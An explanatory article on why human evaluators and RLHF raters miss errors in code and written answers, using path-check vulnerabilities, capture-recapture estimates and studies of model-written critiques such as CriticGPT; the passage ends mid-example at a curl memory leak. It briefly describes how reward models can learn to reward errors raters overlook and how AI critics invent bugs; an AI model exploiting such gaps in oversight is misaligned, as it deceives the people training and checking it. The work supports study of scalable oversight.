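# Why human evaluators miss errors in code and long answers: missing knowledge, failed tracing and other causes

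## What is a missed error, and what can cause one?

An *evaluator* is a person who judges whether code or a written answer is correct. A code reviewer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it goes into use. A peer reviewer reads a manuscript for a journal or conference. A rater, whom some companies call an annotator or an AI trainer, scores answers that an AI model has written. Evaluators overlook many errors, and for different reasons. One lacks a fact about a software library, another loses track of the steps in a long calculation, and a third could have found the error easily but never checked for it.

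Raters' scores affect more than the answers they read, because developers use them to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. Annotators first rank several outputs of a model. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such rankings, so that it can score any output, even one that no person has read. Finally, they adjust the language model until it more often produces text that scores well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) identifies the core object of this process as the pairwise label, a rater's record of which of two answers is preferable.

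A rater who overlooks an error in one answer, and so prefers it to a correct one, gives the reward model a wrong example. A single wrong label does little harm, but if many raters overlook the same kind of error, the reward model can learn to score that error well, and the language model can learn to produce it. Hiring more raters may not help much, because raters who work under the same conditions can make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this reduces the effective sample size. As models become more accurate, their mistakes also become subtler and harder for trainers to spot, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

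### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* is an error in the material that the evaluator did not report, for whatever reason. This includes a problem the evaluator noticed but thought too small to mention. A *false alarm* is a report of an error that does not exist.

An evaluator could avoid misses altogether by objecting to every line, and then nobody would read the objections. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the trade-off into a formula. They were building an automated code reviewer at OpenAI, but the accounting fits a human one equally well. The value of reporting a suspected problem is

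P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P(correct) is the chance that the problem is real, C(saved) is the cost that catching it avoids, C(verification) is the cost of having a person check the report, and C(false alarm) is the damage if the report is wrong. Take some invented numbers. A real bug would cost ten hours, checking a report takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes two more. A report with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 3 − 1 − 1.4 = 0.6 hours. At 20% it is worth 2 − 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 hours, and the reviewer would do better to keep quiet. Anything that reduces misses by making evaluators more suspicious has to pay this price.

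Errors also differ in origin. A *natural error* is one the author or the model made unprompted, while a *seeded error* is one an experimenter inserted on purpose and so knows is there. A person or a model can write a *critique*, which is a list of claimed problems in an answer, each tied to a specific passage.

### A path check with two holes

A short Python function contains one error of each of two quite different kinds. The function is GPT-4's work, and it appears, with a model-written critique, in McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The task is older. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Cut down to its working lines, with shorter names, GPT-4's solution does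 this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The `os.path` module is part of Python's *API* for handling files. An API is the set of functions and rules through which a program uses a library or service. The module's `abspath` function turns any path into an absolute path, which starts at the root of the file system. The `startswith` test then checks whether the first eight characters of that path are "/safedir".

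The best-known trick for escaping a directory fails here. In the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd", the two dots mean "go up one level", so `abspath` shortens the path to "/etc/passwd", which does not begin with "/safedir". Two other ways of escaping the directory do work.

The first is a neighbouring directory with a similar name. The path "/safedir_other/x" begins with the right eight characters, so it passes the test and the function opens a file outside "/safedir". Anyone who reads Python can find this error by tracing that path through the code line by line, but professionals still ship it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, Anthropic's TypeScript library for its Claude models had the same flaw until version 0.81.0 because its check compared path prefixes without adding a separator at the end.

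The second route is a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another file or directory. Suppose "/safedir/link" points to "/etc/passwd". The string "/safedir/link" passes the `startswith` test, but the operating system then follows the link and opens the password file. To catch this, a reader has to know that making a path absolute doesn't necessarily resolve its links. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `abspath` only normalizes the text of the path, while `realpath` eliminates symbolic links. A reader who thinks an absolute path always gives the file's real location can trace the code correctly and still approve it.

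Perry and colleagues' results fit this account. Four of the 33 participants with an AI assistant (12%) solved the task securely, compared with four of the 14 without one (29%). Most of those who succeeded already knew that a path needs to be canonicalized (reduced to its one true location) or came across the idea while searching the internet. The numbers are small, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, although many were in effect judging the assistant's output.

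CriticGPT, the model that wrote the critique, commented on the `startswith` line. The comment listed both symbolic links and similarly named directories as dangers, and recommended `os.path.commonpath` "or a more robust method of path containment". This function returns the longest path that several paths share, comparing whole directory names instead of characters. The outcomes below assume that the program opens a file only when the shared path is exactly "/safedir".

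| Path requested | After `abspath` | `startswith` test | `commonpath` test | `realpath`, then `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | unchanged | opens | opens | opens |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `/safedir_other/x` | unchanged | opens | blocks | blocks |
| `/safedir/link` (to `/etc/passwd`) | unchanged | opens | opens | blocks |

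So the critique's fix, `commonpath`, closes only the first hole. To close both, the programmer has to apply `realpath` to the requested path and to "/safedir" before comparing them. Even after reading a comment that mentioned the leak, a rater who trusted the critique and adopted `commonpath` alone would have approved a function that still leaks files.

Both holes have also appeared in one real program, the reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) covers the prefix hole and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers the symbolic link hole.

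### What would have turned the miss into a catch?

If a reviewer approves the function, we can find the cause by asking what would have led the same reviewer to report the hole in the same code.

- A *knowledge miss* is one that the evaluator would have caught with a particular fact in hand. For the link hole the fact is "`abspath` does not follow symbolic links".
- A *tracing miss* is one that the evaluator would have caught with the intermediate steps, or the link between two parts, written out. For the neighbouring directory the steps are: `abspath` leaves "/safedir_other/x" unchanged, `startswith` returns true, the file opens.
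- An *attention miss* is one that becomes a catch once somebody tells the evaluator to look for that kind of error or at that place, for instance "check whether any file outside /safedir can get past the `if`".

Tracing fails largely because *working memory*, the short-term store that holds information while a person processes it, has room for only a few items. This function's five lines hardly strain it, so a competent programmer who misses "/safedir_other" probably never tried such a path. If the same logic were spread over six functions in four files, a failed trace would be the more likely explanation.

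The cause of a missed error depends on the reader and on how the code is written, as well as on the error itself. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like “os.path.commonprefix()”*, followed the neighbouring-directory hole through decades of Python code. In pip, Python's package installer, the check used `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares character by character even though it sits in a module for paths. If the check uses `startswith`, a reviewer can find the hole by tracing, because the function's name describes what it does. The name and module of `commonprefix` suggest that it respects directory boundaries, so a reviewer needs to know that it doesn't. The faulty check was in pip from 2019 to 2026, and a nearly identical copy went out in over 61,000 proposed code changes meant to fix a different path vulnerability. The harm in pip itself was slight. *CVE-2026-1703* (2026), from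 Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the severity as low, at 2.0.

Observing evaluators without changing anything rarely shows what caused them to miss an error. Among Perry and colleagues' participants with an AI assistant, those whose path check was insecure reported much more trust in the assistant than those whose check was secure, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5. Trust may have stopped the first group from looking for errors, or they may have trusted the assistant because they lacked the knowledge that would have made them doubt it, and the ratings are compatible with both explanations.

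Changing what a reviewer is told has its own difficulty, because most hints help in more than one way. Telling a reviewer that `abspath` ignores links also tells them to look at `abspath`. Writing out what happens to "/safedir_other/x" also picks out the input that matters from all the possible ones. A partial remedy is to put the fact in a reference sheet covering a dozen functions, so that it doesn't direct the reviewer to `abspath`. Another is to try the bare instruction first, because a reviewer who finds the hole with only that already had the fact and could follow the steps.

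### Misses that need two kinds of help, and misses that fit none

Causes can combine, as in a subtler symbolic-link vulnerability in Anthropic's Python library. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34452 Detail*, one version of the library's file-based memory tool checked that a path, once resolved, lay inside the permitted directory, but then returned the *unresolved* path for later file operations. An attacker able to write to the directory could repoint a link after the check and before the file was opened. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know that a link can change between two operations and notice that the function returns the unresolved path. A reviewer who lacks that knowledge and also overlooks the returned path needs a hint about each.

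The flaw is also a *delocalized defect*, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The check and the code that later opens the file each look sound when read alone.

Some misses would happen even with all three kinds of help. A reviewer may fully understand the link hole but leave it out of the report because they believe nobody untrusted can create links in "/safedir". This reviewer disagrees about what counts as an error, and Perry and colleagues' task text leaves some room for that disagreement because it never mentions links. Other evaluators notice a problem but stay silent to spare a colleague or to finish on time, or they enter the wrong score by mistake.

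### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different remedy. Documentation can help with knowledge misses, but only if the evaluator has some reason to open it. The raters in McAleese and colleagues' study were free to consult reference manuals. Python's documentation has included a note about `commonprefix` since 2002, but misuse continued for two decades, and Larson concludes that documentation isn't enough. Showing evaluators the fact at the line of code where it applies works better. Astral, which makes the code checker Ruff, now offers a rule that flags `commonprefix` and suggests `commonpath`, and Python has deprecated `commonprefix` as of version 3.15.

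Documentation does not help a reviewer who knows what `startswith` does but never worked through the right input. That reviewer needs a smaller change to read, a written trace, or the chance to run the code on "/safedir_other/x" and see that the file opens. A reviewer can also miss an error because the code needed to spot it isn't on the screen. Trębacz and colleagues found that an AI reviewer that could read and run the whole codebase caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. They did not test people, but a person who sees only the changed lines lacks the same context.

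An instruction to look is the remedy that takes the least effort, and it suits a reviewer who has the knowledge and can do the tracing but spent the time on something else, such as whether the function handles a nonexistent file. Without the instruction, the reviewer's attention may depend partly on working conditions, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that what raters notice can shift with the circumstances in which they label. The instruction can raise false alarms, for the reasons in the formula above. It also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that `abspath` doesn't resolve symbolic links. That reviewer will go to the right line, try "/safedir/link", see that it begins with "/safedir", and approve the function again.

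## How is it established that an evaluator missed an error?

To establish that a reviewer who approved the path check missed its holes, someone else has to know the holes are there. Researchers mostly learn about errors by planting them, asking a second evaluator, having a person confirm a model's critique, running stronger tests, or looking for later bug fixes. Each method finds some kinds of errors more readily than others, so a study can conclude that most misses come from inattention when its method could hardly have found any other kind of miss.

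### Planting the error

The weakness of seeded errors is that they include only the kinds people think to plant. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on manuscripts with 145 seeded errors. One type changes a "2.25× speed-up" in the abstract to 2.5× while the results still give 2.25×. Another replaces "we train on distinct splits with no overlap" with a statement that training and evaluation used the same split, although the setup section still describes separate ones.

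Each of these errors takes one sentence to describe, and a reader can confirm it by comparing two passages of the same paper. Anyone who misses the changed speed-up would probably catch it if told to check the abstract's numbers against the results. Seeding errors like these therefore over-represents misses caused by inattention. Some seeded errors do require outside knowledge. One type adds "(p = 0.08)" to the phrase "significantly outperforms the baseline", and the reader has to know that 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. But people can only plant errors that they understand themselves, including the contractors who inserted bugs into code for OpenAI's work on CriticGPT.

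*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1972 proposal by Mills to use seeded errors to estimate the number of natural ones. The method assumes that a tester finds the same share of both. If a tester finds 15 of 20 seeded errors, or 75%, and also finds 30 natural errors, the estimate is 40 natural errors in total. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that seeded errors are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. If the tester in this example had found only half of the natural errors, there would be 60 of them.

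Experimenters can instead put real errors back. The experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that Briand and colleagues reanalysed used defects that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. Such errors are realistic, but they include only errors that somebody had already found.

### Asking a second evaluator

If two people review the same code separately, any real error that only one of them reports is a miss by the other. This method selects for easier errors, because one reviewer has already caught each of them. It also over-represents misses of attention and tracing when the reviewers have similar training, since they then differ mainly in where they looked and how far they followed the logic. If neither knows that `abspath` doesn't resolve symbolic links, neither will report the security hole those links create. A security specialist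 as the second reviewer would reveal more misses caused by missing knowledge.

Two reviewers' lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. An ecologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch indicates what share of the population was in the first. According to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for two proofreaders in 1975. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspection, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch.

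Suppose the code contains N errors. The first reviewer finds each one with probability p and the second with probability q, so they find about n1 = pN and n2 = qN errors. If their finds are independent, about m = pqN errors appear on both lists. Then

n1 × n2 / m = (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, those 10 are half the total, so the total is 20. The formula gives the same result: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

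If the code also contained ten errors like the link hole, each requiring a fact that neither reviewer has, the reviewers would still find 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20. But the code would contain 30 errors, and the reviewers together would have missed 14 of them. The ten extra errors don't change n1, n2 or m, so no calculation from those three numbers can reveal them.

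Less extreme differences between errors cause a similar bias. In general, the formula gives about

N × (average p × average q) / (average of p × q)

where the averages run over all the errors. If the errors that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top and the estimate is too low. Other departures from the assumptions push it up, as these invented cases show:

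| Situation | n1 | n2 | m | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, all equally easy to find | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, plus 10 that need a fact both reviewers lack | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 easy errors (each reviewer finds 90%) and 10 hard ones (30%) | 12 | 12 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Two specialists, each finding all 10 errors in their own field and 2 of the other 10 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
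| The first case, plus 3 false alarms from each reviewer | 15 | 13 | 6 | 32.5 | 20 |

The last row has a counterpart in ecology, where mistakes in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that enter the count but never turn up again (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026). Similarly, if two reviewers describe the same defect differently and nobody notices that their reports match, the defect is counted as two, each found only once. The risk is greater with a delocalized defect, because one reviewer may report it at the check and the other at the code that later opens the file.

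Eick and colleagues had no document with a known number of defects, so they could only ask their inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues could compare estimates with true totals because they used the NASA data, in which software professionals had each searched requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They tested several estimators on all 139 possible pairs of inspectors who had read the same document. The estimator that rests on the same assumptions as the formula above was typically 45% too low, and it produced an estimate for only 112 of the pairs. If the estimate of 20 errors in the worked example were also 45% too low, the true total would be about 36, and both reviewers would have missed 20 of them instead of 4.

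Multiplying every estimate by a fixed correction left the total too low for some documents and made it too high for others. Briand and colleagues concluded that the method isn't accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that estimates are too low when the method's assumptions aren't met.

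Adding more evaluators of the same kind doesn't remove a blind spot they share, and an estimate based on their findings doesn't reveal it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from computer logs. Two of the logs tended to lose the same records because a single outage hit both. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277. For code review, the equivalent would be a second evaluator with different knowledge, or a method that doesn't depend on reading.

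### Confirming a model's critique

A model's critique can supply some knowledge that the evaluators lack, and a person then decides whether each claimed problem is real. This can expose errors that a whole team missed because nobody on it had the relevant knowledge. However, the method only identifies errors that the model can find and the person can confirm, which probably favours errors with a short proof, such as a documented fact or an input that makes the program fail. Errors that take a day of calculation to confirm are more likely to be left out, so failures to trace a long series of steps are under-represented.

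Sometimes the error is in the answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from experts in each area. They at first judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. The disagreement led the experts to re-examine their own solutions, where they found subtle errors they had missed. In every such case Astra's answer was right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

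When experts check a model's apparent errors, they may find that most are not the model's mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent model errors from six sets of test problems. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for the rope tension P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same value. One question did not say which of two conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

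For four of the six sets, though, the physicists examined only questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's attempts. If the key and the model agreed on a wrong answer, nobody rechecked the question. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, point out that checking only the labels a reviewer disagrees with overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because correcting those labels can only raise its score.

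A statistical method can correct for imperfect human labels, but it has the same problem as capture-recapture. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if evaluators' labels serve as the truth, an AI judge's measured accuracy is only its agreement with those evaluators. The judge's real error rates can be recovered if the evaluators' error rates are known and if judge and evaluator err independently. The second condition fails when both miss an error because they lack the same fact.

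### Running stronger tests

A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one, so it doesn't depend on what a reader notices. Shen and colleagues used tests to label 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks. A patch counted as wrong if it failed a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS. Across the 30 best agents that the SWE-ABS developers examined, the stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original ones.

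Shen and colleagues then rechecked every label against seven written rules and changed 11 of the 90. Eight patches went from wrong to correct. For seven of those, the failing test required a detail of the official fix that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. For the eighth, the test was broken. Three patches went from correct to wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test covered. A bug in the team's checking script had also affected the labels. The script missed failures that appear only at the end of Django's log, so the team wrongly dropped three patches from the sample.

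These corrections changed the measured miss rate even though the reviews stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 at its high effort setting had accepted 55% of the wrong patches under the original labels and 45% under the corrected ones.

Even the corrected labels may be too strict. Shen and colleagues used a model to classify the 55 wrong patches. It classified 32 as failing a test of behaviour that the task description did not require, and only 6 as failing a test of behaviour that it clearly required. If a reviewer approves one of those 32 but would have rejected it if told what the official fix does, the approval looks like a knowledge miss. But the missing fact is a requirement nobody stated, so the approval may have been right. Strict tests can therefore make knowledge misses look more common than they are. They also leave out errors that appear only on inputs the test writer never considered,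 such as the link hole if the writer did not think of creating a link.

### Looking for later bug fixes

Errors can also come to light when a program fails in use, even if no reviewer knew enough to spot them. Later fixes can therefore reveal gaps in knowledge that every reviewer on a project shared. They are more likely to reveal errors that disturb ordinary use than errors that only an attacker would trigger, like the one in pip's path check.

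Connecting a bug fix to an earlier review is difficult. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) count a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) to change it includes a bug-fixing commit (a saved set of changes) that touches the file. They identify bug-fixing commits by words such as "fix" or "error" in the message. The rule covers 57% of their files, and they do not present it as ground truth. The earlier reviewer may have missed nothing, because the bug may be older than the change under review or the requirements may have changed since.

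The records are also noisy. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025) examined 1,477 bug reports and classified only 35% as bugs. A commit that fixes a bug usually makes other changes too. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in such commits contribute to the fix, and much of the rest is in documentation and test files. So a file can appear in a bug fix without having contained the bug.

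Researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ to find the change that introduced a bug. It looks up which earlier commit wrote the lines that the fix altered. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) cites evidence that SZZ often fails when the fix and the original mistake don't overlap in the code. If a programmer closes the link hole by adding a new line that calls `realpath`, that line has no earlier version to look up. SZZ is also likely to miss delocalized defects, because the fix may be in a different file from the change that caused the problem. A sample built with SZZ will therefore tend to contain too few of the errors that evaluators missed because they failed to trace the code through several parts of a program.

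## What have model-written critiques shown about the errors people miss?

A model's critique can reveal an error that several people have already missed. It doesn't directly show why they missed it, because a good critique quotes the faulty passage, states any fact the reader might lack and explains the reasoning, all at once. Evidence about causes has to come from the kinds of error that critiques reveal and from the information the evaluators already had.

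### Flaws in summaries

Two years before CriticGPT, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critiques on a task that requires little special knowledge. Labelers read a passage, such as a short story or news article, and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. In one example from the training data, a story's narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve", but the summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention a video game. The passages in the experiment were longer, up to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 words.

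Six labelers worked on each question, each under a different condition. The summary came from a model, from a person answering honestly, or from the same person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to detect. For each kind of summary, one labeler worked alone and another saw eight comments from a model, any of which they could adopt with a click.

Labelers who saw the comments listed about 50% more flaws. To test whether the extra flaws came only from clicking on bad comments, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the lists. Labelers working alone had found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and labelers with comments 45% of the time. The writers judged about the same share of the listed flaws to be valid in both groups (73% and 71%), so the extra flaws were not mainly invalid ones.

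Most of the extra flaws were minor, although labelers also found more major and critical ones. The biggest increase was in omissions, where the summary left out something it should have covered, while inaccuracies rose less. Unlike a false sentence, an omission gives the reader nothing in the summary to check against the passage. Labelers may also have overlooked omissions more easily because they were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

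Missing knowledge probably explains few of these misses. The passage contained most of what a labeler needed, and Saunders and colleagues describe the task as not very hard for people. The model had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labelers, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that none of them would have thought of. It is harder to tell whether a miss came from inattention or failed tracing. One labeler may never have asked what the summary left out, while another may have asked but forgotten the relevant paragraph by the end of the passage. Both would accept a critique that named the omission, so their acceptance doesn't show which cause was responsible.

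### Bugs in short programs

McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code and gave their human evaluators generous conditions. The evaluators were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

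The bugs came in two sets, inserted and detected. For the inserted bugs, a contractor edited a subtle error into an answer by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor then had a model critic review the code three times, and was meant to use a bug that the critic missed at least once. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team. The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own errors, taken from ordinary rating work in which a rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

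Contractors scored the critiques by comparing four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and none scored their own work. They had a description of the known bug and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each critique had included it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. If anything, the selection of these bugs worked against the models, because contractors were looking for bugs that a model sometimes missed.

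On the detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. Raters also weighed style, brevity and false alarms, so that figure doesn't measure how many bugs the critiques caught. The detected set is also poor evidence of what people miss, because a person had already caught every bug in it. Those bugs were less severe on average, and contractors' critiques of them were more often comprehensive.

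McAleese and colleagues also tested teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those written by contractors alone, and raters preferred them about 60% of the time. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

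Removing a false alarm can take as much knowledge as finding a bug. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study wrote an encryption function with the Python library pycryptodome. Shortened and with clearer names, it does this:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    box = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = box.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, box.nonce
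```

CriticGPT correctly objected that the function discards the authentication tag, the second value that `encrypt_and_digest` returns. Without the tag, the receiver can't tell whether somebody has altered the message. CriticGPT also objected to the import line, wrongly claiming that the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`. pycryptodome installs under the name `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a sister package. The two comments are worded with equal confidence, and a contractor who knows neither fact can't tell from the code which one is right.

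The contractors could tell the comments apart by checking the manual, though, because each comment raises a narrow question they can look up there. A contractor who reviews the function without the comments has to wonder about the underscore before knowing what to look up.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT claimed a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases they reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication, second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

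The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed a problem, while the 6% was not restricted in that way, so the two figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors people find. Suppose first raters called 1,000 answers flawless, and a second rater working alone would mark down 60 of them. Suppose also that CriticGPT claims a problem in 250 of the answers, including all 60. A rater who received those 250 without any critiques would still mark down 60, which is 24%. In that case, OpenAI could have used the critiques to choose which answers to recheck, but they would not have helped anyone see an error.

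At the other extreme, the 250 answers might be no worse than the rest. A rater working alone would then mark down only 15 of them, and the critiques would account for the other 45 of the 60 that assisted raters marked down. CriticGPT probably did better than chance at picking out bad answers, so the true number is likely to be between the two extremes. A third group of raters, judging the same 250 answers without the critiques, would have shown how many of the 60 were marked down because of the critiques.

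Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a problem the model invented. Still, McAleese and colleagues report hundreds of errors in answers rated "flawless", so the first raters clearly passed some errors that other people considered serious once they saw them.

### Why did the contractors catch fewer bugs?

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques of the inserted bugs "in some detail" and gave three reasons for the gap, in order of importance: contractors wrote shorter reviews; they sometimes lacked domain knowledge, for example of a particular Python library; and some bugs were hard to spot. The ranking is a judgement without counts, so we can't tell how much more shorter reviews mattered than missing knowledge.

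In the same study, the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from making more guesses. Contractors may have made fewer comments because they stopped looking after the first serious problem, or because they thought the other problems they saw were too small to mention. They may also have known too little about the library to write more, in which case their shorter reviews were partly a result of missing knowledge.

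The category "hard to spot" explains even less, because it would cover both a bug that an evaluator missed by failing to trace the code correctly and a bug obscured by a misleading variable name.

The ranking also covers only the gap between contractors and models, meaning the bugs that models catch and contractors miss. The causes of that gap can be quite different from the causes of the contractors' misses overall. If contractors miss 30 bugs because they lack a fact and another 30 because they lose track of a long calculation, a model that knows the facts but loses track of the same calculations catches only the first 30. Missing knowledge then explains the entire gap but only half of the contractors' misses.

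Another experiment by McAleese and colleagues suggests that this could happen. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, without running the code. Such problems depend more on logic than on knowledge of libraries. The contractors' accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and the critiques made no significant difference because the critics couldn't spot the bugs either.

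The main study also used tasks in which people were unlikely to miss errors by failing to trace the code. The answers in the training data averaged between about 310 and 400 tokens, which is a few dozen lines of code. None of the tasks involved several files, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. OpenAI describes the work as focused on errors that a critic can point out in one place. Task difficulty ranked low for these short programs, but it might rank higher for large ones.

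### From short answers to whole codebases

Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI has since moved on to a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. When this reviewer comments on a proposed change, the programmer changes the code in response 52.7% of the time.

AI reviewers of this newer kind give a better view of what people miss in real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change became part of the project, while in the rest human review had missed the bug and it was found only later. The AI reviewers saw the project as it stood at the time, with restricted internet access and no hint that a bug existed.

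The best of them, which ran on Claude Opus 5, listed 64.2% of the missed bugs among its five most serious findings. A reader with enough knowledge and patience could therefore have found most of the missed bugs from the change and the surrounding code. The same reviewer listed 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught, so bugs that people miss tend to be harder for models too.

The odds that an AI reviewer would catch a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or a test run, after adjustment for factors such as the size of the change. Yang and colleagues also tested two very large private codebases at one company, where only 22.8% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Detection was up to 25.5% lower in the private codebases, and visibility explained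 about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models had been trained on some of the public projects, and perhaps on the later fixes.

People and models also tended to catch different bugs. Human reviewers did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. This fits the idea that reviewers often read for style and structure and don't work out how the code might fail. However, Yang and colleagues measured only whether a review included the known bug and did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that lists more suspicions has an advantage here too.

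An AI review can also narrow what a person looks for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review found barely any seeded issues beyond those it listed. ChatGPT's reviews had missed some high-severity issues, which the developers most needed to find themselves.

### Old defects in curl

Some of the longest-lived errors with public explanations come from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of C code and more than twenty billion installations. Besides reviewing the code themselves, its developers use strict compiler settings, several conventional code analyzers and fuzzing, which runs a program on malformed inputs. People using AI tools have still found many defects in it since August 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026)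 that engineers at one security company, AISLE, found 35 of its published vulnerabilities.

One defect that AI tools found had been there for over a decade. It is a memory leak in code that handles Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity, and Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, gives the report that exposed it. Simplified, the code does this:

```c
/* gss_unwrap() has put newly allocated memory in output_token */
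if(output_token.length != 4) {
  return CURLE_BAD_CONTENT_ENCODING;
}
/* a few lines later */
gss_release_buffer(&unused_status, &output_token);
```

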